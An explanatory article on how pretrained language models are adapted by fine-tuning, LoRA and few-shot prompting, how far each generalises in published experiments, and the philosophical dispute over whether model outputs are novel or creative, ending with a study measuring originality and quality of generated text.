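# Fine-tuning, few-shot learning and the novelty of what AI models produce

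## How a pretrained model is adapted

A pretrained model is a neural network that has already learned from a very large, general collection of text or images. Developers adapt it to particular work in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of material, which changes the network itself. Few-shot prompting leaves the network unchanged and places a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that a user supplies for the model to continue. With either method, a general model can take on a house style, a file format or a skill that it does not show by default. The added material is tiny compared with what the model learned from earlier, which is why people disagree about whether the results, such as a story from a fine-tuned model, contain something new or rearrange old text following the new examples. Which is more plausible depends largely on what each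 method changes and how far the change extends beyond the examples.

### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The cat sat on the" it might give "mat" a probability of 30 per cent, "floor" 12 per cent and "parliament" almost zero. The computation is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the adjustable numbers in it are the model's weights, or parameters.

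Pretraining sets the weights. A training program takes a passage from the collection, computes the model's prediction for each token from the tokens before it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020 that made few-shot prompting widely known, has 175 billion weights and went through 300 billion tokens of text, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Today's leading models have upwards of a trillion weights and tens of trillions of training tokens, by the figures in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from an AI company. (Image generators mostly learn by removing noise from pictures, but developers pretrain and fine-tune them in the same two stages.)

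In sampling, a program produces text by drawing one token at random according to the model's computed probabilities, adding it to the end of the text, and running the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt yields different texts on different runs, and a fairly long sample is very likely to be a string of words that nobody has written before. A serious claim that a model's output is novel therefore has to specify a stricter test than whether the exact string is new.

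The weights of a pretrained model encode grammar, facts, styles, common procedures and, for some passages, enough detail to reproduce the wording, but they do not contain a library of documents that one could open and search. A model straight out of pretraining, called a base model, simply continues text. It may continue a question with another question, because many web pages consist of lists of questions.

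### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects pairs of inputs and wanted outputs. One pair might have "I eated the purple berries" as input and "I ate the purple berries" as output. The training program runs the model on the input followed by the correct output, and records the probability that the model gave to each output token when it came up. The loss turns these probabilities into a single number. Writing *x* for the input and *y* for the output, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss for one pair is

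L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

or in words, the negative log-probability of the wanted tokens, added up. If the model gave "ate" a probability of 0.2, that token contributes 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it would contribute 0.11, and at certainty nothing.

In the gradient step, the program then computes how fast the loss would rise if each weight *w* increased slightly, and moves *w* in the direction that lowers the loss: *w* becomes *w* − η·∂L/∂*w*. The learning rate η is small, often a few ten-thousandths. The program repeats this for each batch of pairs, and one pass through the whole set is called an epoch.

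The loss measures only how well the model predicts the target tokens in their positions, so a different but equally good correction of the sentence counts as an error. It doesn't measure performance on inputs outside the training set. The model's behaviour on those inputs changes as a side effect, because training adjusts weights that the model uses for every input. People call this side effect generalisation when it is useful.

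Training for too many epochs can also be harmful. With enough epochs, the loss on the training pairs falls towards zero because the weights come to fit those particular outputs. The loss on held-out pairs, which the developer kept back for testing, typically falls for a while and then starts to rise. At that point the model is overfitting: it is learning accidental details of the training examples rather than what they have in common. With further training, it memorises the training outputs and reproduces them nearly word for word. To prevent this, developers usually stop training where the held-out loss is lowest, but that point varies a great deal between models. When Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned open models for 50 epochs on strings from artificial languages, the median best epoch was 7.5 for the Llama-2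 family and 37 for Llama-3.

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the fine-tuning data does not exercise. Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, retested models on their earlier abilities after further training on code or mathematics. Forgetting tended to worsen as training continued, and code caused more of it than mathematics. A common remedy is to mix earlier training data with the new data. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts together with its original instruction and reasoning data.

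### LoRA and reinforcement fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning of a large model leaves the developer with a second complete copy of it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, offered a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which is now the standard one for people without a large budget. A model keeps most of its weights in rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and trains a correction to it in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

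W = W₀ + BA

A weight matrix W₀ of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 in all, or 0.8 per cent of the original count. The correction BA is also 4,096 by 4,096 and can alter every entry of W₀, though not independently, because each of its columns is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the correction is initially zero and the model is identical to the pretrained one. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

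Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to GPT-3 with rank 4 and corrections to only two kinds of matrix, which cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The small size of a LoRA file does not by itself rule out memorisation, because a novel of 100,000 words takes up only about 0.6 megabytes as plain text.

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded the capacity of the thin matrices. The results on forgetting are more mixed. After continued training on 20 billion tokens of code, Biderman and colleagues measured a score of 0.545 on earlier abilities with full fine-tuning and 0.617 with LoRA, while in mathematics the two scores were nearly equal (0.613 and 0.616). *LoRA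 vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that some choices of learning rate and scaling make LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six such methods and finds that LoRA has the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. A small update is therefore reasonably likely to preserve old abilities if settings such as learning rate and scaling are well chosen.

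Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to supply the desired output, while reinforcement fine-tuning requires only a way to score outputs. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and a scorer grades them. The scorer may be a program that checks a mathematical result or a second model trained to predict human raters' preferences. A gradient step then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Because the model trains on its own answers, training strengthens only outputs it could already produce with some probability. Each score also carries very little information. Thinking Machines estimated roughly one bit per answer, or 320,000 bits for 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. Consistent with that estimate, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning while training about 3 million weights in a model of 8 billion.

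Companies usually apply both kinds of fine-tuning to a base model before releasing it, a sequence called post-training. This can make the model much more useful. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, in which annotators preferred the outputs of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the raw GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

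### Few-shot learning

Before GPT-3, "few-shot learning" meant learning to learn. Researchers would build thousands of small tasks, each of which might give a network one labelled picture of each of five kinds of object and a new picture to classify. The kinds changed from task to task, so memorising them didn't help. Training across the tasks instead favoured weights that could make use of whichever five labelled pictures the network was given. In the inner loop, the network adapts to one task, and in the outer loop, training over many tasks makes it good at adapting.

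Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, carried the idea over to prompts. Here pretraining serves as the outer loop. Ordinary text is full of small repeated tasks, such as vocabulary lists or quizzes with answers, and to predict the next line of a list a model has to pick up the pattern from the lines above. Nobody designs these tasks. They come with the text. The inner loop takes place while the model processes a prompt, and its other name is in-context learning. A prompt with two examples can be as short as this:

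```
cold -> hot
early -> late
tall ->
```

The first line alone doesn't show whether the arrow means "opposite" or "another word about temperature". The second line shows that it means "opposite", so a capable model will give most of its probability to "short". The two examples don't change the model's weights, so without them the model behaves as it did before.

Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 64.3 per cent with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with several. The last score was higher than any fine-tuned model had reached under the same closed-book conditions. Examples hardly helped on other tasks, such as judging whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, where GPT-3 stayed close to chance.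 Guruprakash and Krithika point out that results also change with the wording of the prompt and the order of the examples.

One explanation of why few-shot learning works involves attention heads, components of the network that, at each position in a text, pick out earlier positions and pass information forward from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes heads that complete repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" has occurred once and "Mrs" occurs again, such a head picks out the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dalloway". These heads appear in a short phase early in training, at about the time when models become markedly better at using their context. Some of them also match items that are similar rather than identical, which could allow a model to copy a relation and not just words. The evidence that these heads cause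 the improvement is strongest for very small models; for large ones it is mostly correlational.

Another explanation, proposed by Xie and colleagues in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022), is that the model uses the prompt as evidence about which task is meant. In this account, each pretraining document has a hidden theme or format, which the model must infer from the opening lines to predict the rest well. It makes the same inference from a few-shot prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tasks "opposite" and "temperature word" start out equally likely, and that "cold -> hot" has a probability of 0.8 under "opposite" and 0.4 under "temperature word". After that line, the probability of "opposite" is two-thirds. If the next line, "early -> late", has a probability of 0.8 under "opposite" and 0.001 under "temperature word", the probability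 of "opposite" rises above 0.999.

The two accounts could both be true, since pattern-copying heads might help carry out the inference. Another proposal is that a model processing examples internally performs something close to gradient descent. The Bayesian account leaves the least room for novelty, because few-shot prompting adds no skill if the examples only select a task the model already learned in pretraining. Brown and colleagues left this question open and thought the answer differs by task. They reasoned that GPT-3 must have learned translation in pretraining, whereas unscrambling words or using a made-up word after one definition looked more like learning on the spot.

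### How far each route generalises

Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting are hard to compare fairly, and early comparisons often set a large prompted model against a small fine-tuned one. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, matched the models and the number of examples, and found that fine-tuned models could in fact generalise well to unfamiliar test sets. Another problem remained, because a pretrained model may already have seen the test material.

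In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then compared the probabilities it assigned to right and wrong answers. One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities in a training set of 3,600 examples. The names of the tested celebrities always came before their descriptions ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…"), and the model had to identify the name from the description. Accuracy was close to the maximum with the dataset in the prompt, but close to zero after plain fine-tuning. The original model scored higher than the fine-tuned one, at roughly chance level, because the fine-tuned model always assigned higher probabilities to names that had served as outputs in training.

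The loss explains much of this. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, use the example "Plato taught Aristotle". Training on this sentence raises the probability of "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", but gives the model no training signal for predicting "Plato" after "Who taught Aristotle?". When the sentence is in the prompt, the attention heads can access both names and the relation between them, whichever name the question asks for. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined training methods that do enable models to answer reversed questions. They found that success depends on training the model to predict the missing name, and that the model appears to store the two directions separately in its weights.

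A larger test in the 2025 comparison used material more like real knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 categories, replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. A model might learn that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and then be tested on the claim that gruds are rony. Prompting did better than fine-tuning overall, most clearly on reversals and on two-step deductions like this one, but it brought hardly any improvement for categories with only one stated fact in the articles. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right when other facts in the hierarchy supported them. With a smaller model, Flash-8B, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on the deductions.

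Better training data also narrows the gap between fine-tuning and prompting, and sometimes reverses it. Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from documents in its prompt, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the expanded set beat prompting in many cases. The inferences all followed from the original documents, so in one sense the added text contained nothing new, but the fine-tuned model could use them only after they were written out.

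Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found much the same in *New News*, using 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y, and a question asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion weights or more answered well when the item was in the prompt and poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. After fine-tuning on questions and answers they had generated from the news themselves, the larger models did almost as well in mathematics and coding as they did with the item in the prompt. But when the researchers placed the news item before each training question, the models learned almost nothing. They suggest that the item already made the answer easy to predict, which would have kept the loss, and therefore the changes to the weights, small.

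Reasoning before answering helps with some of these failures. Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then used reinforcement fine-tuning to train it to write out a chain of recollections before its answer. On two-step deductions, it did almost as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt, and the benefit carried over to a second body of facts not used in the reinforcement stage. Pure reversals remained hard, and the model failed at them even with 16 attempts per question when it didn't write out its reasoning. When it did, it listed the names it remembered and checked each against the description. This sometimes worked, but the model still did much worse than one with the documents in its prompt.

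So far prompting looks more flexible, but these experiments all test what a model can infer from particular facts. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a system of rules from samples, which is closer to learning a style. They used 18 open models of up to 13 billion weights and artificial languages whose grammars generate strings of symbols. Their measure is the chance that a model gives an unseen grammatical string a higher probability than a string with a single error, so guessing would score 0.5. After fine-tuning on around 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. Prompts contained at most 32 examples so that they would fit in every model, and average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. This comparison favours fine-tuning because it used more examples. With equal numbers, fine-tuning still did better for most models, although prompting came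 close with Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

None of the test strings appeared in the training samples, so memorizing a list was not enough to succeed. The researchers then changed the grammar one rule at a time, up to five rules, without further training. Fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods handled the nearest variant of the language but did poorly on the more distant ones. In ordinary English, fine-tuning did generalize better to unfamiliar material on a standard test of whether one sentence implies another, but Ghosh and colleagues found signs that the models' pretraining data had included that test's data. Where they could rule out such overlap, a few hundred examples were enough for new strings under the original rules, but neither method generalized far once the rules changed.

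## The dispute over recombination and originality

People who disagree about whether AI models produce anything new often use "new" in different senses. A string in an artificial language is new if the model did not see it in training, but few people would call it original in the way a poem can be. Some of the best-known arguments are also about meaning or authorship more than novelty.

### Senses of "new"

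Margaret Boden, whose terms most of this literature uses, distinguishes psychological creativity, in which an idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, in which it is new to the world. A child who works out without help that adding consecutive odd numbers from 1 always gives a square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) is creative only in the psychological sense, because the ancient Greeks already knew this.

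For a model, the nearest thing to "new to the person" is "absent from the training data". Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, point out that the personal and historical senses of novelty nearly coincide for models. Developers train models on nearly all the text they can get, so a text missing from the training data may well never have been written before. Franceschelli and Musolesi also add a sense of their own, novelty for the beholder. A poem can astonish a reader who has never met anything like it, even though many similar poems exist. They suspect that this explains much of the creativity people see in models.

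Novelty is also hard to prove because nobody can easily establish what is absent from training data the size of the internet, as Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. Fine-tuning sets and prompts are much smaller, so one can at least check whether an adapted model's output copies them.

It also matters which part of the output is new. A retold joke has new wording but an old idea. A Hemingway pastiche about an invented fishing trip has new wording and perhaps new events, but an old style. Cubist painters applied a new style to familiar subjects such as guitars and bottles. Software can easily find repeated wording, but recognizing repeated ideas usually takes a knowledgeable reader, and such readers disagree with one another.

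Novelty alone is easy to produce, since even a page of random letters has it. The psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger therefore defined creativity in 2012 as originality together with effectiveness, meaning that the product must also be useful, valuable or fitting. Theirs is now the standard definition. Boden's definition adds surprise. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) observe in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that patent law similarly requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious to someone skilled in the field.

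### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Nagarajan and colleagues give a joke as an example: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline connects spies and shoes, which otherwise have little to do with each other, and the joke's writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question.

Exploratory creativity means finding something new within the rules of a field. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. The move startled experts, but it was legal under rules that people had played by for thousands of years.

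Transformational creativity changes the rules. For example, the inventors of non-Euclidean geometry gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which made possible triangles whose angles do not add up to 180 degrees. Whether something counts as transformation or exploration depends on how one describes the rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* finds transformation even in plot twists.

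Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that models can combine ideas and explore a field but not transform it. A model picks each step according to probabilities learned from human text, so, they reason, it follows the field's existing rules even when it reaches their limits. They make an exception for fine-tuning that pushes a model away from the patterns in human text. In 2023 they thought such training could in theory make a model forget old rules and form new ones, but that the fine-tuning done by companies was in practice making the text less varied.

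This argument seems too quick. Low-probability steps still happen sometimes, and a long series of ordinary steps can lead to a strange result. The sentence "suppose the parallel postulate is false" is ordinary English. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) describes a method that exploits this. The model first alters the rules of a problem, keeping its fixed requirements, and then looks for solutions under the altered rules. A sceptic could fairly answer that the method's designers supplied the transformation.

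Few tests of transformational creativity exist. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) describes it as understudied, and Franceschelli and Musolesi suspect that no systematic test of it is possible. They do name things that would change their minds, such as a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style or a new geometry, though very few humans would meet that standard.

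### Stochastic parrots

The most famous sceptical phrase comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by information about how the forms combine and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" refers to the element of chance. With a premise about meaning that appears in Bender's lecture slides, the argument goes roughly like this:

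1. A language model learns only from the form of language, that is, from which words occur with which.
2. Form alone gives no access to meaning.
3. So a model's text recombines forms from its training data, without reference to what they mean.

The "stochastic parrot" metaphor is mainly an argument about understanding. In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), Bender explains that it is partly about people not being fooled by model-generated text. In a later blog post, *Stochastic Parrots*, she calls the phrase one attempt to make vivid what models do when people use them to produce text. Nothing in the argument's premises prevents a recombination from being new. Novelty does not require understanding, since a well-shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order that no pack has ever been in.

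The originality of stitched text depends on how long the stitched sequences are. If they are whole sentences, the output is a collage, and the sceptic is right about originality even if wrong about meaning. If they are single words, the model is doing what every English writer does. Software can measure the length of the sequences where the training text is available. The artificial-grammar experiments already count against the crudest version of the sceptic's claim, because the fine-tuned models succeeded with strings they had not seen. A store of whole strings could not explain that success, though short local patterns might explain part of it.

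The premise that models learn only from form also fits some adapted models poorly. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a program may run the model's code or check its answers, and the resulting scores carry information about what works. Whether that information amounts to meaning is debatable, but training on it favours correct outputs over common ones, which could make a model's outputs less like its source texts.

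Langland-Hassan replies more directly, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, that a model contains no saved text to cut and paste, only statistical relationships among words. This goes too far, since a model's weights can hold enough detail to reproduce some passages word for word. The more interesting evidence he cites is a comparison of eight GPT-4 sessions with 24 undergraduates on the Torrance Tests, a standard set of creativity tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object. GPT-4's best session equalled or beat the best student on fluency, flexibility and originality. The test questions are under copyright and were probably not in the training data, but good answers to similar questions may have been.

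### Ted Chiang on choice and intention

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has a different complaint, which he set out in a *New Yorker* essay in August 2024. In Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024), he puts it briefly: a novelist needs control over every sentence, and a short prompt cannot give it. He expanded on this in an interview with Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*. Set out in steps, the argument is:

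1. Art is a concentrated form of intention, because its maker has chosen every part of it.
2. A short prompt contains few choices.
3. A generative model turns that small input into a large output, so most of the result reflects nobody's intention.
4. So the result is not art, and the person who wrote the prompt is not its author.

Chiang imagines a kiosk where a customer types in a plot. A librarian behind it finds the closest book, changes the names and hands over the text. Chiang grants that real models may return something further from any single original, but thinks this makes no ethical difference. Yet he would accept as an author anyone who read the library's books and then wrote a novel, even a clichéd one. His test therefore doesn't depend on originality, and a generated novel would fail it even if it were wholly original.

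Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic*, in a passage reproduced by the blogger Boucher, objects that Dada and surrealist artists deliberately gave up control to chance, and that making fewer decisions need not mean less creativity. Chiang can partly answer this objection. Philip K. Dick tossed coins and consulted the *I Ching* to plot *The Man in the High Castle*, and Chiang finds this acceptable because Dick still wrote the book. A collage arranged by chance is harder to reconcile with Chiang's view, because chance determines the form of the work itself.

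Chiang's argument assumes short prompts, but adapting a model can involve much more input. A novelist who fine-tunes a model on all her books, or puts forty of her own paragraphs in a prompt, has supplied thousands of choices, though none are specifically about the new text. Langland-Hassan thinks that models trained on small, carefully chosen collections may become more prominent, but leaves open whether they will give a stronger impression of an individual viewpoint. Chiang also wants an artist's tool to offer fine control and predictable effects, as Photoshop does. A fine-tuned model may reliably write in the novelist's style without her being able to predict its next sentence.

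Chiang holds that the value of art lies partly in the context of its making, so no finding about the text could refute his conclusion. He also thinks that nobody could respond with rapture to every picture from a machine that makes another at each press of a button, because knowing how the pictures were made would make them seem disposable. Researchers could test this supporting claim by showing people the same pictures with true and false accounts of their origin and comparing the responses.

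### Kitsch and the likeliest word

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, criticise the product itself. They take their criteria for kitsch from Tomas Kulka's book *Kitsch and Art*. Kitsch appeals to stock emotions such as love or nostalgia. Its form is competent and conventional, so that anyone recognises the subject at once. And it has little artistic value, because it adds nothing to what people already associate with that subject. They argue that models produce it almost inevitably:

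1. Next-token training rewards the prediction of frequent continuations, which makes conventional wording likely.
2. Broad emotions are more common in the training text than complicated ones, so models tend towards them as well.
3. Reinforcement fine-tuning on human preferences then favours whatever raters tend to like.
4. Models have no artistic intention of their own.
5. So when people use models to generate art, they generally get kitsch.

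Klinge and colleagues took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. They had GPT-4o reduce each one to a short premise, then write a new story from the premise without seeing the original. In the main study, 101 readers compared pairs of stories without knowing where they came from. Each reader first chose one of four definitions of kitsch. Those who defined it as emotionally charged writing judged the model's story kitschier in 85.1 per cent of judgements. The figure was 70.6 per cent among those who defined it as easy, accessible writing, and 31.8 per cent among those who defined it as bad art. Readers preferred the model's story in 67 per cent of all comparisons.

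The study's design probably exaggerates the difference. One original story begins with a man on a park bench who sips from a hidden bottle whenever the joggers are out of sight. The premise drawn from it includes the phrase "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", which keeps the emotion but omits the scene on the bench. A human writer working from that premise might have turned sentimental too, but no human wrote from it, so the study lacks that comparison. The study also used a single model that had already been post-trained, so it cannot separate the effect of next-token prediction from the effect of training on human preferences.

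In theory, next-token training alone does not make text more conventional than its sources. A perfect predictor would give an unusual phrase the same probability it has in human writing, and ordinary sampling would then produce such phrases as often as people do. The text becomes more conventional if the sampling settings favour the most probable tokens, or if post-training has shifted the probabilities towards conventional phrasing. The most likely continuation also depends on context, so after fifty pages of Gertrude Stein it is an unusual sentence.

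Fine-tuning therefore changes what the kitsch argument predicts. A model trained on one eccentric writer is likely to reproduce that writer's habits, so its output could be strange by general standards. The output could also be a safe imitation of the writer, which is close to Kulka's idea of kitsch as borrowing styles that other artists invented. Klinge and colleagues find it hard to imagine a training method that would solve the problem. If readers who share their definition of kitsch found a fine-tuned model's stories no kitschier than human ones, that would be evidence against their view. They also expect research done entirely by models to be conventional, so a surprising mathematical result from such research would also be evidence against them.

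### Process and output

One reply to all three arguments is that people recombine too. Langland-Hassan mentions Bob Dylan's debt to Woody Guthrie and Raymond Carver's to Hemingway. The spy joke consists entirely of old parts, and so does most of what Boden calls combinational creativity. These examples show that recombination does not disqualify a work, but not that a model's combinations are any good or that they are more than slight variations on its sources.

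Several philosophers who deny that AI is creative accept that its products can be new. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, holds that generative systems make new images and that something can follow rules and still be creative, but that these systems are not creative because they model agency without having it. Berys Gaut's example of spilled paint supports this kind of view. Someone knocks over pots of paint in a studio, and the paint happens to land on a canvas as a beautiful and original picture. Gaut does not call the person creative, because the picture was pure luck.

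Gaut denies that AI is creative because it lacks what he calls "flair". Helliwell (2026), in *Can AI Create with flair?*, argues that AI can have flair, and notes that Gaut himself allows for the skilful use of chance. Langland-Hassan compares a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. The strings harmonise when someone strums them, and this is no accident even though the guitar has no intentions.

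Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, think this comparison is incomplete, because a well-tuned machine might produce the same thing every time. They propose that creativity is an ability, which a system has if it has made something new and valuable and could do so again, in varied ways and not at random. Intention is good evidence of this ability but not a requirement. They argue partly from how people talk, including the growing use of the phrase "creative AI" in books and news, though they admit that some of those uses may come from people denying that AI is creative. The proposal is useful even without that evidence, because repeated success and variety can be observed.

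Franceschelli and Musolesi draw a similar distinction, between product and process. They think that AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools in a loop, show some creativity in their products but lack it in their process, because they have no motivation or intentions of their own and do not keep learning from experience. Prompting and fine-tuning only partly supply that learning, since a prompt's effect does not last and fine-tuning happens only when a developer runs it.

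The distinction between process and product also has practical consequences. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede (2026) uses two cases from mathematics to argue that some uses of AI displace experts' creative work, which could lower the value of doing science even if the problems get solved.

### Claims that evidence can settle

Whether a model is an artist, or creative in the fullest sense, depends largely on definitions. But the dispute also contains claims about what adapted models produce, and these could turn out to be false:

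1. Adapted models mostly stitch together long stretches of existing text. Searching the pretraining and fine-tuning data for matches can test this for wording, though not for ideas.
2. Their prose stays conventional whatever they train on. Blind comparisons with skilled human writers would count against this if readers found the model's prose just as fresh.
3. Post-training makes outputs more alike. Researchers can give a base model and its post-trained version the same prompts and compare the spread of results.
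4. Models repeat their training examples when a task calls for new combinations. In an artificial task with a fully known training set, a program can count the outputs that are both valid and new.
5. Fine-tuning only brings out what the pretrained model could already do. Giving the original model many attempts at the same problems tests this.
6. Models cannot produce anything that is both valuable and new to the world. A correct solution to a problem that had defeated mathematicians would be enough to refute this, even if people went on arguing about whether it was exploratory or transformational.

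## Examples in the prompt and the novelty of text

A model given unusual examples in its prompt might write something unusual of its own, or it might just copy the examples. Researchers need a measure of novelty to tell the difference. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that combines a text's originality with its quality, and used it to test whether more novel examples lead to more novel writing.

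### A score for originality and quality

Originality here means the share of a text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that are absent from the model's training data. A text of 30 words contains 26 runs of five words (words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6 and so on), so if 13 of them never occur in the training data, the text's originality is 0.5. The researchers used runs of four, five and six words because nearly all shorter runs occur somewhere in the training data and nearly all longer ones are absent from it. They could only measure originality for models whose training data is public, so they chose two such families, OLMo and Pythia.

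For quality, GPT-4o marked each text from 1 to 5 against a checklist, and the researchers rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1. The marks agreed moderately well with those of human annotators, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.62 depending on the task. The novelty of a text is then the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

The harmonic mean of originality and quality penalises imbalance between the two. A text with originality 0.8 and quality 0.4 scores 0.64 / 1.2, or about 0.53, while a text with 0.6 on both scores 0.6. An ordinary average would rate them equally. A text scores zero if it is copied from the training data, even if it is polished, or if it is nonsense, even if it is completely new.

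The study used three tasks. In the first, the model continues a children's story from its opening line. In the second, it writes one line of poetry following an instruction, such as to end on a given word. In the third, it solves "MacGyver" problems, which are practical problems that must be solved with everyday objects. The quality checklists cover relevance, coherence, correct grammar and whether a solution would physically work, but not imagination or beauty, so a high mark for quality mostly means that the text is competent and does what the prompt asked.

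The researchers also scored each dataset's reference answers as a stand-in for average human writing. The reference stories are a poor stand-in, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them.

### Five unusual examples

*Beyond Memorization*, the study's first version, describes the experiment with examples, which used OLMo-7B, a base model with about 7 billion weights. The researchers scored 1,000 spare examples from each dataset for novelty and kept the most novel tenth. They then gave the model 250 test prompts per task, each preceded by five examples from that tenth, and compared the results with what the model produced when the five examples were chosen at random. The table shows average novelty for runs of five words, including scores for OLMo-7B-Instruct, a post-trained version of the same model.

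| Task | Five random examples | Five novel examples | Post-trained model | Dataset's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.547 | 0.503 |
| Line of poetry | 0.258 | 0.308 | 0.594 | 0.363 |
| Practical problem | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.560 | 0.728 |

Novel examples in the prompt helped slightly but statistically significantly with poetry and practical problems, and made almost no difference to stories. In poetry, the share of unseen word sequences rose by 15.5 per cent on average, and the researchers describe the lines as more expressive. The most novel tenth of the lines hardly changed, though, so the examples seem to have improved ordinary lines but not the best ones.

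The base model's poetry novelty score of 0.258 is well below 0.40, the approximate harmonic mean of its average quality (0.394) and average originality (0.413). The difference arises because the study computes novelty for each line and then averages the results. Many lines must have done well on one measure and badly on the other, either because they were competent but used familiar words or because they were unfamiliar but didn't do what the instruction asked.

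The small gains are also hard to interpret. The researchers picked the examples by their combined score, so the examples were probably both better written and more unusual, and either property could have helped. More seriously, the score compares a text with the training data but ignores the prompt. The novel examples are by design full of word runs that the training data lacks, so a phrase copied from one of them would count as original. Some of the rise in originality could therefore be copying. Counting the word runs that each output shares with its five examples would show whether it is.

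Quality rose slightly in all three tasks when the prompt included novel examples, for instance from 0.458 to 0.480 on the practical problems. But in the revised version of the study, which covers more models and uses better quality judgements, Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that prompting methods, including novel examples, have a much smaller effect than changing the model and often raise originality while lowering quality.

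Asking for novelty directly was no better. In one test, the researchers told the post-trained model to avoid phrases from its training data. In another, they used "denial prompting", in which GPT-4o listed the main ideas in the model's answer and the researchers forbade those ideas in the next prompt. Both methods lowered quality in every task. For stories and poetry, higher originality made up for the loss, but on practical problems novelty fell.

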